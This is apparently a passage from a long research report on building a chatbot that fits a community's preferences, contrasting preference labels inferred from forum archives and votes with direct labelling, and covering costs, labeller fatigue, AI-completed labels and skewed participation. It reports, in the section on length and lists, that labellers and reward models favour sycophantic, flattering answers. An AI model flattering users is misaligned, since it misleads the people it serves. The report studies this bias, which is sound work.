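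Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people rather than from adapting to each person. But the PRISM answers were sampled independently from models, and Zhang and colleagues found that answers sampled this way are a poor basis for learning different values. Personalisation might have helped more if the answers had given people more to disagree about.

### Wikipedia editors who ran their own labelling

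A community can also discuss its disagreements before anyone trains a model. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a tool for Wikipedia editors who patrol recent changes to articles. The editors labelled these changes instead of chatbot answers, recording whether each one damaged the article and whether its author had acted in good faith. The tool appeared on the page where they already reviewed changes, so labelling took little extra effort.

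Each editor gave an individual label and could mark it as low confidence. Every change also had one shared label, meant to express the consensus, which any editor could alter. When someone's label differed from the shared one, the tool suggested a discussion. The shared label did not simply follow the majority, because under Wikipedia's rules voting can't replace discussion.

Over about a week, 12 editors chose and labelled 757 changes, and 57% of the changes were labelled by at least two people. After arguing over whether adding too many links counts as damage, the editors rewrote the project's definition of "damaging", with "not damaging" as the default. They also excluded changes that only administrators could see, and wrote a statement warning that the data did not represent Wikipedia's edits as a whole and that any use on Wikipedia outside the project would need a strong consensus.

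The confidence marks helped Kuo and colleagues tell firm disagreement from uncertainty, which a single reward score can't do. Conflicting labels pointed to a real difference of opinion when confidence was high, and suggested an unclear case when it was low.

Five other editors checked the shared labels by discussing 33 changes whose Wikibench labels differed from those in an older project. In that project, one editor had labelled each change alone. The five editors' conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the older ones, which is encouraging, though 33 changes is a small sample.

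The researchers also used the labels to compare two programs that detect damaging changes. ORES was trained on editors' explicit labels, while Revert-Risk was trained on which changes other editors had undone. ORES scored an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random damaging change above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. In one case, a vandal had repeatedly undone an editor's repair, and Revert-Risk wrongly flagged the repair as damage.

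Revert-Risk's developers had found the opposite ranking when they tested both programs on changes that editors had undone. Each program therefore did better on the kind of data it had learned from, which suggests that the changes editors undo differ somewhat from the ones they consider damaging. A gardening forum could face the same choice between training on removed posts and asking members which posts deserved removal.

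Wikibench relied partly on outsiders, since the researchers built the tool, recruited the editors and offered each of them $150. One participant also worried that less prominent editors would follow well-known ones whose labels they could see, much as visible scores influence votes on Reddit. A forum could reduce this influence by hiding other members' labels until each person has given their own.

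### Length, lists and tired labellers

People who give careful opinions may still reward features that have little to do with quality. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Between two otherwise equal answers, one that was 100 characters longer would win 61% of the time. Longer answers may contain more useful material, but even after allowing for length, participants gave higher ratings to sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Specific, concrete advice raised ratings about twice as much as sycophancy did, so participants also rewarded substance.

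Training can exaggerate these tastes, turning a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained technical jargon, it was preferred in 54.4% of cases, and when only one used a list, it was preferred in 65.5%. The researchers then made pairs that differed mainly in one such feature and asked three people to judge each pair. For jargon, reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the majority of those people more than half the time.

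PRISM limited answers to 50 words to reduce the effect of length and to keep participants from tiring. Community Alignment may have accidentally introduced a difference in length, because the instructions for Llama's default answer included a request to be short and those for the three varied answers did not. Users of the dataset should check whether people rejected the default answer for its values or for its length.

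The evidence on fatigue is mostly indirect. PRISM's participants could continue each conversation for up to ten turns, but many stopped after the required two. Judgments are also inconsistent within a single session. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked people to both rate and rank four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. A method of predicting their choices is unlikely to do much better. The gardening forum could keep sessions short and repeat a few questions to see how often members change their minds.

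### Labels completed by AI

Paid labellers may also let a chatbot do the work. The best measurement so far is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to the workers' records on the platform. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The true rate of AI assistance among these workers may be higher, because most also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe.

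Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers, but more than half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. A developer who relies on the detector and ordinary approval checks would therefore miss most AI-completed preference labels.

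AI use can be much more common on other platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They checked the written answers for signs of AI use, mainly copying and pasting, and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. These signs don't prove that someone used AI, but false positives could hardly explain such a large difference. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none, although a drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the data.

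*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in survey studies after 2022 than before. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about this problem, and 9 of the 155 respondents said they had themselves used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

AI labels do more harm when they make up a larger share of the total and when the AI's choices differ more from people's. Suppose gardeners pick answer A 70% of the time and a chatbot picks it 30%. If AI produces 1% of the labels, the measured preference for A falls only to 69.6%. At 8% it falls to 66.8%, and at 84% to about 36%, which reverses the result.

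AI labels are also poor substitutes for a particular person's judgment. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and the four conversations the person had judged. It picked the same favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the participants' own consistency. However, its choices ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as people's choices did, so a developer who looked only at overall results might not notice that the labels came from an AI. Unpaid members who label for their own forum have less reason to use a chatbot, though some may do so to save time.

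### What labelling costs

PRISM's 1,500 participants spent an average of 70 minutes each, including the opening survey, and produced 27,172 sets of ratings. That works out to about 3.9 minutes per set, or about 58p in pay at £9 an hour.

If a Community Alignment comparison took the same time, it cost between $1.80 and $5.80, depending on the hourly rate. The whole dataset would then have cost between about $420,000 and $1.35 million in pay. The assumed time could easily be too low for comparisons with written reasons. The estimate also leaves out the ten practice tasks each labeller completed, the platform's fees, translation and quality checks.

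Suppose the gardening forum wanted ten members to judge each of 500 questions, or 5,000 comparisons in all.

| Time per comparison | Total time | Cost at $28 an hour | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 167 hours | $4,700 | $15,000 |
| 4 minutes | 333 hours | $9,300 | $30,000 |
| 6 minutes | 500 hours | $14,000 | $45,000 |

By comparison, He and colleagues generated their training data for eight subreddits for about $7. The forum could save money by asking three members per question instead of ten, but it would learn much less about where members disagree.

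Using volunteers would remove most of the financial cost, but labelling would still take members' time. If 100 members shared the 5,000 comparisons and took four minutes over each, each member would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some of the Wikipedia editors declined their payment because they saw labelling as part of their usual volunteer work. Gardeners might feel the same if the assistant would save them from answering the same question about yellow leaves every week.

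## How accurately text reveals what a community prefers

Training data that costs $7 is good value only if it matches the community's preferences often enough. A developer can check it against the community's votes or against what members say when asked, and a method can do well on one check and badly on the other. For example, a method that ranked a popular joke above a careful diagnosis would match the votes but might not match what members want from an assistant.

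### How well models predict votes

Votes are the easier check because many forums already have them. DGRO matched vote labels on about 64% of pairs, and ComPO's reward models matched them on 64–66%. In *VASTU*, Goyal and colleagues compared several kinds of model on one task, using 75,000 comments posted between May 2016 and February 2017 in 15 subreddits about games, science, advice, politics, and questions and answers. Half of the comments had scores in the top 5% for their subreddit and counted as valued. The other half scored below the 70th percentile.

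They measured accuracy by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the Wikibench comparison. Here it is the probability that a model scores a random valued comment above a random other comment, with ties counting as half. This is a kind of pairwise accuracy, but the figures aren't directly comparable with those for SHP, because the two comments usually come from different threads and there is a wide gap in popularity between them.

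| Model | Training for the task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT | On all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, with the parent comment | Fine-tuned | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | Separately on each subreddit | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B, comment only | Fine-tuned | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, with the parent comment | None, only a prompt | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, comment only | None, only a prompt | 0.58 |
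| GPT-5-mini, comment only | None, only a prompt | 0.53 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The parent comment is the one a comment replies to. Models given the parent comment were also given a description of the subreddit.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that models have to learn a community's preferences from its own data, and that prompting is not enough. The gap between trained and prompted models is partly due to the scoring. The prompted models answered only yes or no, and two comments with the same answer counted as a tie, so a model got no credit for being more confident about one than the other. GPT-4o's published scores imply that, when shown the parent comment, it recognised about 30% of the valued comments and wrongly accepted about 6% of the rest. Roughly two-thirds of pairs would then be ties. When GPT-4o gave different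 answers to two comments, it was right nearly nine times in ten.

GPT-4o therefore erred mainly by accepting too few comments. According to the paper, plain prompting missed over 80% of valued comments overall. That figure fits GPT-5-mini better than GPT-4o, since GPT-5-mini's scores imply that it missed nearly 90%, while GPT-4o seems to have missed about 70%. A developer who wanted preference pairs could ask a model to compare two comments instead of judging each one separately, which would avoid the need to set a threshold for accepting comments.

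The results also bear on how much communities differ. Training ModernBERT separately on each subreddit improved its score by only 0.01 over training one model on all of them, and scores varied by about 0.04 between subreddits. Similarly, ComPO found that adding a subreddit's name barely helped the reward models. However, each separate model learned from about 4,000 comments and the pooled model from about 60,000, so a community's own comments were far more useful per comment.

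The researchers also found that the features that predicted approval varied between subreddits. Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice subreddits, but a slightly negative sign in those about games, science and politics. Writing in the first person was also a positive sign in the advice subreddits but a negative one in the science subreddits. The pooled model could still do well because a comment's topic usually reveals which subreddit it came from.

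It isn't known how high any of these scores could go using text alone. A comment in the top 5% for its subreddit probably appeared early in a busy thread, which a model can't tell from the comment's text. An accuracy figure also means little without the cut-off for "valued". ModernBERT scored 0.79 when only the top 1% of comments counted as valued and 0.70 when the top 10% did.

### Choosing among four comments

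VASTU covers only 15 large subreddits. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested models on 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. In the main task, a model reads a post and a profile of the community, then must pick which of several comments (four on average) the community liked best. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from popular posts and comments.

DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate of 17 models at picking the best comment from a set of four, choosing correctly 40.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 38.6%, Grok-4 37.3%, and the weakest model 29.6%, while guessing would score about 25%. These scores are much lower than others in this area, mostly because the models had more options to choose from. A model that is twice as likely to pick the best comment as any one of its rivals would be right 40% of the time with four options and 67% of the time with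 two. On this rough conversion, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as the methods that reached 64–72% on pairs.

Lin and Wei wanted to know how a community's support was divided among the comments, but Reddit gives only each comment's net score and the share of votes on the whole post that were upvotes. They therefore estimated the hidden counts. Let $U$ and $D$ be a comment's upvotes and downvotes, $s = U - D$ its score, and $r$ the post's upvote share. If the same share applies to the comment, then

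$$U = \frac{r\,s}{2r-1}, \qquad D = \frac{(1-r)\,s}{2r-1}$$

They then smooth the result by adding $r k_0$ imaginary upvotes to every comment, where $k_0$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Finally, they divide each comment's total by the sum of the totals in the set.

On the tomato thread, the three answers had scores of 200, 40 and 90. If 90% of the votes on the question were upvotes, the formula gives the answer with a score of 40 an estimated 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes. That answer could equally have had 100 upvotes and 60 downvotes, but the formula would still estimate 45 and 5 because it assumes that every comment on a post is equally divisive. Before smoothing, each answer's share of the support is its share of the total score, so the method adds little to the scores. The formula also doesn't correct for timing, so the answer from 08:30 would count as the favourite despite its head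 start.

Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to models having less data about them. Another possible reason is that small communities cast fewer votes. If the favourite comment has six points and the next has five, one voter could change the correct answer, and no model could predict that from the text. A gardening forum with 1,000 members would probably have both problems.

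Another task shows how easily a model can seem to understand a community. GPT-4o read a post, several comments and the estimated support for each, and picked the matching community profile 84% of the time. Without the support figures, it kept 92% of that accuracy. It could evidently recognise the community from the topic, but it picked that community's favourite comment only 39% of the time.

Both papers tested models from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, but the published results don't show whether they are better at this task. More reasoning did not reliably help in these studies. GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 31.5%, below DeepSeek-V3. A forum could cheaply test a current model on a few hundred of its own pairs.

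### Comparing people's writing with their own answers

Votes can't show whether members would make the same choice in private. To test this, researchers need both a person's writing and the same person's answers to questions. Most studies that compare the two measure values or opinions, so they are only indirect evidence of which of two answers a person would prefer.

In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 online workers to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people completed the Schwartz Value Survey, which measures ten values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The researchers counted how often each person used words from 16 themes and compared the counts with the survey scores.

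The links made sense but were mostly weak. For example, people who wrote about religion tended to score higher on tradition, and those who wrote about honesty scored slightly higher on benevolence. The links were even weaker among 1,260 Facebook users, whose status updates were not about values. Forum posts are more like status updates than essays about one's values, so the Facebook result is probably the better guide to a forum archive.

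Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues later built a larger dictionary of words associated with each value and found similar results. For seven of the ten values, counts of these words had correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 with people's own reports. A correlation of 0.4 means that the word counts account for 16% of the variation in the survey scores.

Language models can use context, which word counts ignore. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from casual chats, and the results agreed moderately with the same people's questionnaire answers. When participants compared charts of the two sets of results without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better and 25% chose the model's. The model did worst on values that had never come up in the chats.

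A model can easily mistake silence about a value for opposition to it. *Value Faces* (2026) had a model rate each value from 1 to 5 based on a person's conversations, with a separate option for "no data". In a pilot without that option, the model gave low ratings to values that people had not discussed. Even if the gardening forum's archive contains nothing about privacy, its members may still mind an assistant repeating their questions elsewhere.

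When text and a questionnaire agree only weakly, either may be wrong. Boyd and colleagues also asked people to describe what they had done in the past week. Themes in the essays about values were linked to 14 of 27 kinds of everyday behaviour, and questionnaire scores to only 6. The researchers conclude that people's own words are the better measure. But the comparison favours text, because the behaviours also came from essays, and a person who mentions church in one essay is likely to mention it in another. Text also had more chances to show a link, since there were 16 themes and only ten questionnaire values, and a correlation as weak as 0.1 could count as a link.

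### Tweets and survey answers from the same people

The clearest comparison of opinions comes from *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021). The researchers matched 1,129 people's tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines with the same people's answers to surveys in 2020 and early 2021. Five of the researchers read the tweets and judged whether each writer was for, against or neutral, so a poor classifier did not cause the mismatches between tweets and survey answers.

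More than 90% of people whose tweets seemed to oppose masks or vaccines, or support Trump, said the same in the survey, leaving out those whose answers were neutral. But about 30% of people who seemed to support masks or vaccines gave the opposite answer, as did about 25% of those who seemed to oppose Trump. The readers almost never recognised people whose survey answers were neutral. People seem to tweet about a subject mostly once they have made up their minds.

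The 30% figure is higher than it would be in practice because Joseph and colleagues chose similar numbers of people with each survey answer, even though 66% of the respondents supported masks and only 15% opposed them. If the readers made errors at the same rate in a group with the real proportions, only about 9% of the people they took for supporters would be opponents.

Even so, the errors would distort an estimate of the whole group's views. Readers misjudged some people on both sides, but the errors mostly go in one direction, so they don't cancel out. Among respondents with a definite view, 81% supported masks, but reading their tweets would put support at about 89%.

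Part of the mismatch between tweets and survey answers was due to time, since some people who had opposed vaccines early on later tweeted about getting one. But two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, however much time separated them. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people are willing to express different views on Twitter and in a survey. They note that the mismatches consistently made people look more liberal on Twitter, whose users lean left.

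### Comparisons between different people

Other studies compare a community's text with a survey of people who did not write it. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one GPT-2 model on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. Each model completed prompts such as "Joe Biden is the" for 30 people and groups, and a classifier rated the completions as positive or negative. The researchers then compared these ratings with a national survey to see which party was warmer towards each person or group.

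The models identified the warmer party 97% of the time, a much higher figure than any result for votes, but the task was easy. Always guessing Democrats would have been right for 70% of the items, and some answers were obvious, such as which party prefers Trump. Searching the tweets for surnames and averaging their tone gave 93%, which is only about one fewer correct answer out of 30. The trained models' typical mistake was about white people, whom the two parties rated only 6 points apart out of 100. The gardening forum would need to detect much smaller differences, such as whether members prefer a cautious or a confident diagnosis.

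In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for Schwartz's ten values in posts from 11,616 subreddits. One classifier detected whether a post concerned a value, and another whether the writer was for or against it. Tradition came up more in subreddits for more conservative US states (a correlation of 0.55) and for more religious ones (0.63).

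These correlations may reflect what people talked about more than what they valued, because they come from the first classifier, which does not distinguish support for tradition from opposition to it. In the same study, r/atheism and r/religion both discussed tradition a lot, and mostly negatively. When the researchers compared subreddits for 32 countries with questionnaires from those countries, the average correlation across the ten values was −0.03, effectively zero. Reddit's users are not typical of their countries, and machine translation may have added errors. Borenstein and colleagues warn against using online behaviour as a direct substitute for surveys.

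Lin and Wei trained a model on Reddit communities' preferences, then tested whether it could predict survey respondents' answers. They used *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which language models had predicted individuals' answers to an international survey only 30–40% of the time. The model trained on Reddit did better than the same model with only a description of the person in its prompt. It may have learned something general about how groups differ, or it may have just improved at multiple-choice questions. The respondents were not members of the communities whose votes it had learned from, so the result doesn't show whether those votes matched members' own answers.

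### Models built from interviews

Models of individual people give more impressive figures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work in which each model, or "digital twin", was built from an interview with one person and then answered a general social survey as that person. The twins' accuracy was 83% of people's own consistency when retaking the survey two weeks later. Models given only demographic details reached 74%, so the interview added 9 points. Adding each person's survey answers to the interview raised the figure to 86%. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a similar figure, 87%, for twins built from survey answers alone.

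A model can score high on these percentages by giving the most common answer. If 95% of gardeners would check the watering first, a model that gives this answer for everyone is right 95% of the time, even if it has no information about how gardeners differ. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) instead measured how well twins predicted which people would score higher or lower on a given question. The correlation was modest, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

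A forum that wants one assistant for everyone doesn't need much of this detail about individuals. But researchers interviewed people about their lives and views in order to build the models, so the interviews covered subjects that people might never have raised on a forum. The method is therefore closer to direct labelling than to inferring preferences from old posts.

None of these studies compares inference and direct labelling on the same community and the same prompts. Wikibench came closest, but its editors labelled changes to articles rather than answers to questions. The gardening forum could run a simple test by labelling a few hundred pairs of replies from votes, density or a language model, then asking a random sample of members to judge the same pairs without seeing the votes or the inferred labels.

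### How many inferred labels equal one direct label

Inferred labels can be useful even if many are wrong, because they are cheap. The number a developer needs depends on how often the labels are right and whether the errors are random.

Suppose each label is +1 if it favours answer A and −1 if it favours answer B, and the true average across members is $\mu$. If a label is right with probability $p$ and the errors are random, the average of the observed labels is $(2p-1)\mu$. To recover $\mu$, we have to divide by $2p-1$, which also magnifies the sampling error. With $n$ labels and a fairly even split between A and B, the variance of the estimate is about

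$$\frac{1}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

The value of a label is therefore proportional to $(2p-1)^2$.

| Accuracy of each label | Value compared with a perfect label | Labels needed to equal one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 64 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 16 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 4 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |

About seven labels that are 65% accurate are as useful as one that is 90% accurate. Small improvements matter a lot when accuracy is low, since raising it from 55% to 60% makes each label four times as useful.

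Direct labels may not be 90% accurate either. If two people make random errors at the same rate and agree on a share $a$ of pairs, their accuracy $p$ satisfies $(2p-1)^2 = 2a-1$. OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 84%. One such label would be about as informative as five labels that are each 65% accurate.

Inferring labels could save the gardening forum's members a lot of time, but the forum may not have enough text. The 5,000 comparisons in its labelling plan would take members 333 hours at four minutes each. At seven inferred labels to one direct label, a language model could match them with 35,000 inferred labels and take none of the members' time. ComPRed's filters left only 1,950 training pairs from r/gardening, which is much larger than this forum. At 65% accuracy, those pairs would be equivalent to about 270 direct labels at 90% accuracy,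 or roughly 18 hours of members' time.

This calculation should use accuracy at predicting members' own choices, but most studies measure accuracy at predicting votes. If a label matches the vote with probability $p$, the vote matches members' own choice with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, then the factor $2p-1$ becomes $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. With $p = 65\%$ and $q = 75\%$, this factor is 0.15, and 28 inferred labels would equal one direct label that is 90% accurate. The value of 75% is only an example, since no study here measured $q$ for chatbot answers.

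### Errors that more data will not remove

Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors remain. Suppose 45% of a gardening community prefers answer A, but labels inferred from the community's archive favour A 60% of the time because it is longer. A million such labels would give a very precise estimate of 60%, which is 15 points too high and wrongly ranks A first. Asking a dozen randomly selected members to choose would typically give an estimate that is off by about 14 points, which is also far too inaccurate to rely on. Asking 100 would reduce the typical error to about 5 points, whereas another million inferred labels would leave the 15-point error unchanged.

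Many of the errors in these studies look systematic. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes in VASTU and found several recurring kinds. GPT-4o tended to reject short, witty or casual comments as low-effort, and it penalised swearing even where the community accepted it. It missed inside jokes in gaming subreddits. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes approved comments that sounded authoritative but didn't meet the community's standards of evidence.

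If GPT-4o labelled the gardening forum's replies, it might similarly rate three polite paragraphs above "Roots first, then feed". Collecting more replies would teach the assistant this mistake more thoroughly. Using several models would help only if their biases differed, which is doubtful if their developers all trained them to be polite and thorough.

Whether a method's errors follow a pattern matters more than its overall accuracy. A method that is right 65% of the time and makes random errors may be more useful than one that is right 75% of the time but always chooses the longer answer. Developers can look for such patterns by checking how accuracy changes with length, tone and topic, instead of reporting a single average.

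### When text and answers should differ

A community's writing and its members' answers may both be accurate even when they differ. Posts can show what a forum accepts while a survey shows what its members endorse, as with the gardeners who think everyone else dislikes brand names.

When a community's posts and its members' direct answers suggest different preferences, repeating both measurements helps to show whether the difference is real or due to error. If careful readers disagree about what a post means, or members change their answers a week later, at least one of the measurements is unreliable. If readers agree, members repeat their answers, and the two results still differ, what the community does probably differs from what it endorses.

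The evidence from Joseph and colleagues partly fits the second case. Their readers agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident, and people's survey answers were fairly stable over time. But repeating the same questions may by itself make two surveys agree more than a tweet and a survey would. The study also doesn't show whether the tweet or the survey answer was more sincere. Someone might tweet in favour of masks to please their followers, or say in a survey that they dislike masks because they were annoyed that day.

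Stigma can also bias survey answers about mental health, as Chu and colleagues point out in their work on eating-disorder communities. Some people may be franker under a pseudonym on a forum than in a researcher's questionnaire. The forum's archive could then be closer to what they think, although it would still be limited to what other members accept.

The gardening forum could ask members whether each reply would be welcome there and whether it should be. If members say that brand names would be unwelcome but should be allowed, a method that learned from the archive to avoid them has learned the current norm correctly. Which answer to train on depends on how the forum will use the assistant. An assistant that posts in public threads may need to follow the norm until members change it, but one that answers newcomers privately has less reason to. Training on the archive could also help an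 unpopular norm persist, because each reply from the assistant would add another apparent example of members avoiding brand names.

### When accepted replies are harmful

In some communities, an assistant trained on a more accurate picture of members' preferences would be more dangerous. Chu and colleagues describe forums and Twitter groups that present eating disorders as a way of life. Members find sympathy and a sense of belonging there, but they also share weight-loss tips and pictures that glorify thinness. A reply that encourages someone to keep fasting could be typical of such a group and popular with its members, but still harmful.

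Chu and colleagues wanted their models to reproduce such views because they were using the models to find communities at risk. They asked each of their six fine-tuned models questions from an eating disorder screening questionnaire and took the most common of 50 answers to each question. The model trained on the community that promoted eating disorders scored highest for concern about weight and body shape, at 45.0. The model for the diet community scored 33.3, and the one for the community opposed to eating disorders scored 13.3.

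The ranking is plausible, but it is based on the models' answers to the questionnaire and doesn't establish what the members believe. The researchers never gave the questionnaire to members because they considered this impractical and potentially unethical. The models learned from tweets that people chose to post in front of others in the group. Some of those people may have wanted to recover and said so only in private, or not at all.

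Suppose a member of such a forum writes that they have not eaten all day, and the best-received reply congratulates them. There are three possibilities:

- The label is wrong. Members upvoted the reply for another reason, such as a kind remark at the end.
- The label correctly describes what the forum accepts, but most members would not want an assistant to say it to someone they cared about.
- The label is correct, and most members would endorse the reply when asked.

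A better way of reading the text could fix the first problem, and asking members could reveal the second. Neither would help with the third, because members would honestly report a preference that could injure them. So an assistant trained on their direct labels would be as dangerous as one trained on their votes.

Someone therefore has to judge harm separately from preference, which is also difficult. Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders labelled 360 tweets for Chu and colleagues, some written by community members and some by models. They agreed only moderately on which tweets were harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.45), partly because posts that seem harmless can still make disordered eating look normal. Excluding replies that both experts consider harmful would remove the clearest cases. Replies they disagree about would need a cautious default, such as leaving them out of the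 training data even if the community voted for them.

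## Whose preferences each method captures

Learning from a community's writing and learning from direct labelling tend to miss different members. Even a perfectly accurate reading of a forum's archive covers only the people who wrote in it, and it gives more weight to those who wrote more. Labelling covers only the people who accept a developer's invitation and finish the task.

### Comments, authors and members

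Suppose the gardening forum wants to know how many of its 1,000 members think bottled tomato feed is a waste of money. Ten regulars have written most of the comments, and 900 members only read.

| Members | Number | Comments each | Total comments | Share who hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 10 | 50 | 500 | 80% |
| Occasional writers | 90 | 5 | 450 | 50% |
| Silent members | 900 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

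If comments reflect their authors' views, counting comments puts support at

$$\frac{500 \times 0.8 + 450 \times 0.5}{950} = 66\%$$

Counting each author once gives 53 supporters out of 100, or 53%. Among all members, 8 + 45 + 270 = 323 are supporters, or 32%. Both counts from the archive show a majority for a view that only about a third of members hold. An assistant trained on the archive would probably tell newcomers not to bother with feed.

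A random sample of 200 members would do much better if everyone in it answered. In 95% of such samples, the result would be within about 6.5 points of the true figure. (The margin is really a little under 6 points, because 200 people are a fifth of the whole forum.)

Weighting regulars and occasional writers differently can't produce the correct figure of 32%. If the regulars as a group get weight $w$ and the occasional writers get $1-w$, the estimate is $0.8w + 0.5(1-w)$, which is never below 50%. A developer could reach 32% only by giving extra weight to authors who oppose the view, and would need to know the answer already to choose those weights.

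The archive alone says almost nothing about the true figure. If $\mu_S$ is support among silent members, support in the whole forum is

$$\mu = 0.1 \times 0.53 + 0.9\,\mu_S$$

Since $\mu_S$ could be anything from 0% to 100%, $\mu$ could be anything from 5.3% to 95.3%. Collecting more comments from the same 100 authors doesn't narrow this range. If silent members agreed with the authors, 53% would be correct, but a developer has to ask some of them to find out.

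Unlike text, votes can capture the preferences of people who never write. But few readers vote either, and a score doesn't show who voted.

### Active minorities and perceived norms

Participation on real platforms is also very unequal. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. Writing about gardening may be more or less concentrated, so a gardening forum's operators would need to count comments per member to find out.

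A small group that writes a lot can change what everyone else thinks is normal. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue from earlier research that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and that seeing them leads people to misjudge what others believe. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* describes one way this can begin. People often overestimate how many others share their opinion, which encourages those with unpopular views to express them. Those views can then spread even though most of the community disagrees.

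On the gardening forum, the ten regulars might believe that everyone thinks feed is a waste of money. A member who uses feed would see that two in three comments are against it and might decide not to mention it. The archive would then become even more one-sided without anyone changing their mind.

### People who are not on the platform

A subreddit's archive has nothing from people who don't use Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 26% of US adults used the site, up from 18% four years earlier. In a 2026 Pew survey, the figure was about 25%, with large differences between groups.

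| US adults | Share who use Reddit, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| College graduates | 36% |
| High school education or less | 12% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20% |

A gardening subreddit would probably have little text from retired gardeners, who may have the most experience. The survey asked whether people ever use Reddit, not whether they post, so those who post could differ from the population even more than these figures suggest. The figures also exclude Reddit users in other countries.

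### Removed posts and departed members

Moderators remove some of what members write. Suppose 40 of 100 replies about feeding tomatoes recommend a brand, and moderators delete 30 of those 40. The archive then has 70 replies, of which 10 (14%) recommend a brand. A method that learns from the archive would treat brand recommendations as rare, although 40% of the original replies contained one.

Gerard and Volkova therefore treat acceptance as evidence of how a community's norms work in practice, not as endorsement. A developer who wants to know what members would write without the moderators needs the deleted posts, which most public archives lack.

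When people leave a forum, their old comments stay in the archive, so a method that learns from it may learn the tastes of a group that no longer exists. The comments in VASTU, for example, date from 2016 and 2017. The archive is also unlikely to record why people left. If a newcomer asked about yellow leaves, got a curt answer and never came back, the archive contains the question but no complaint about the answer. Direct labelling misses this person altogether, because only current members are invited to label.

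Chatbots have given members another reason to leave. Several studies reported that people asked 8–25% fewer questions online after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 subreddits for practical questions with 90 hobby subreddits. Posts in the practical subreddits rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones in the first six months, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Posts to subreddits for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18%, but they had been falling at that rate for years.

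Ibrahim and Zaki did not follow individual accounts, so regulars could have left and others taken their place even if the number of posts stayed steady.

### Text written by AI

Some of the text in a recent archive comes from chatbots, and a method that learns from it may attribute a chatbot's habits to the community. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector on 9 million long comments from 51 large subreddits, written between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. AI text was rare overall, and there was very little in r/SuicideWatch, but it reached 8.5% of long comments in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% in r/askscience that July. About 2% of active users produced all the AI text. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimate, so the exact amount is uncertain.

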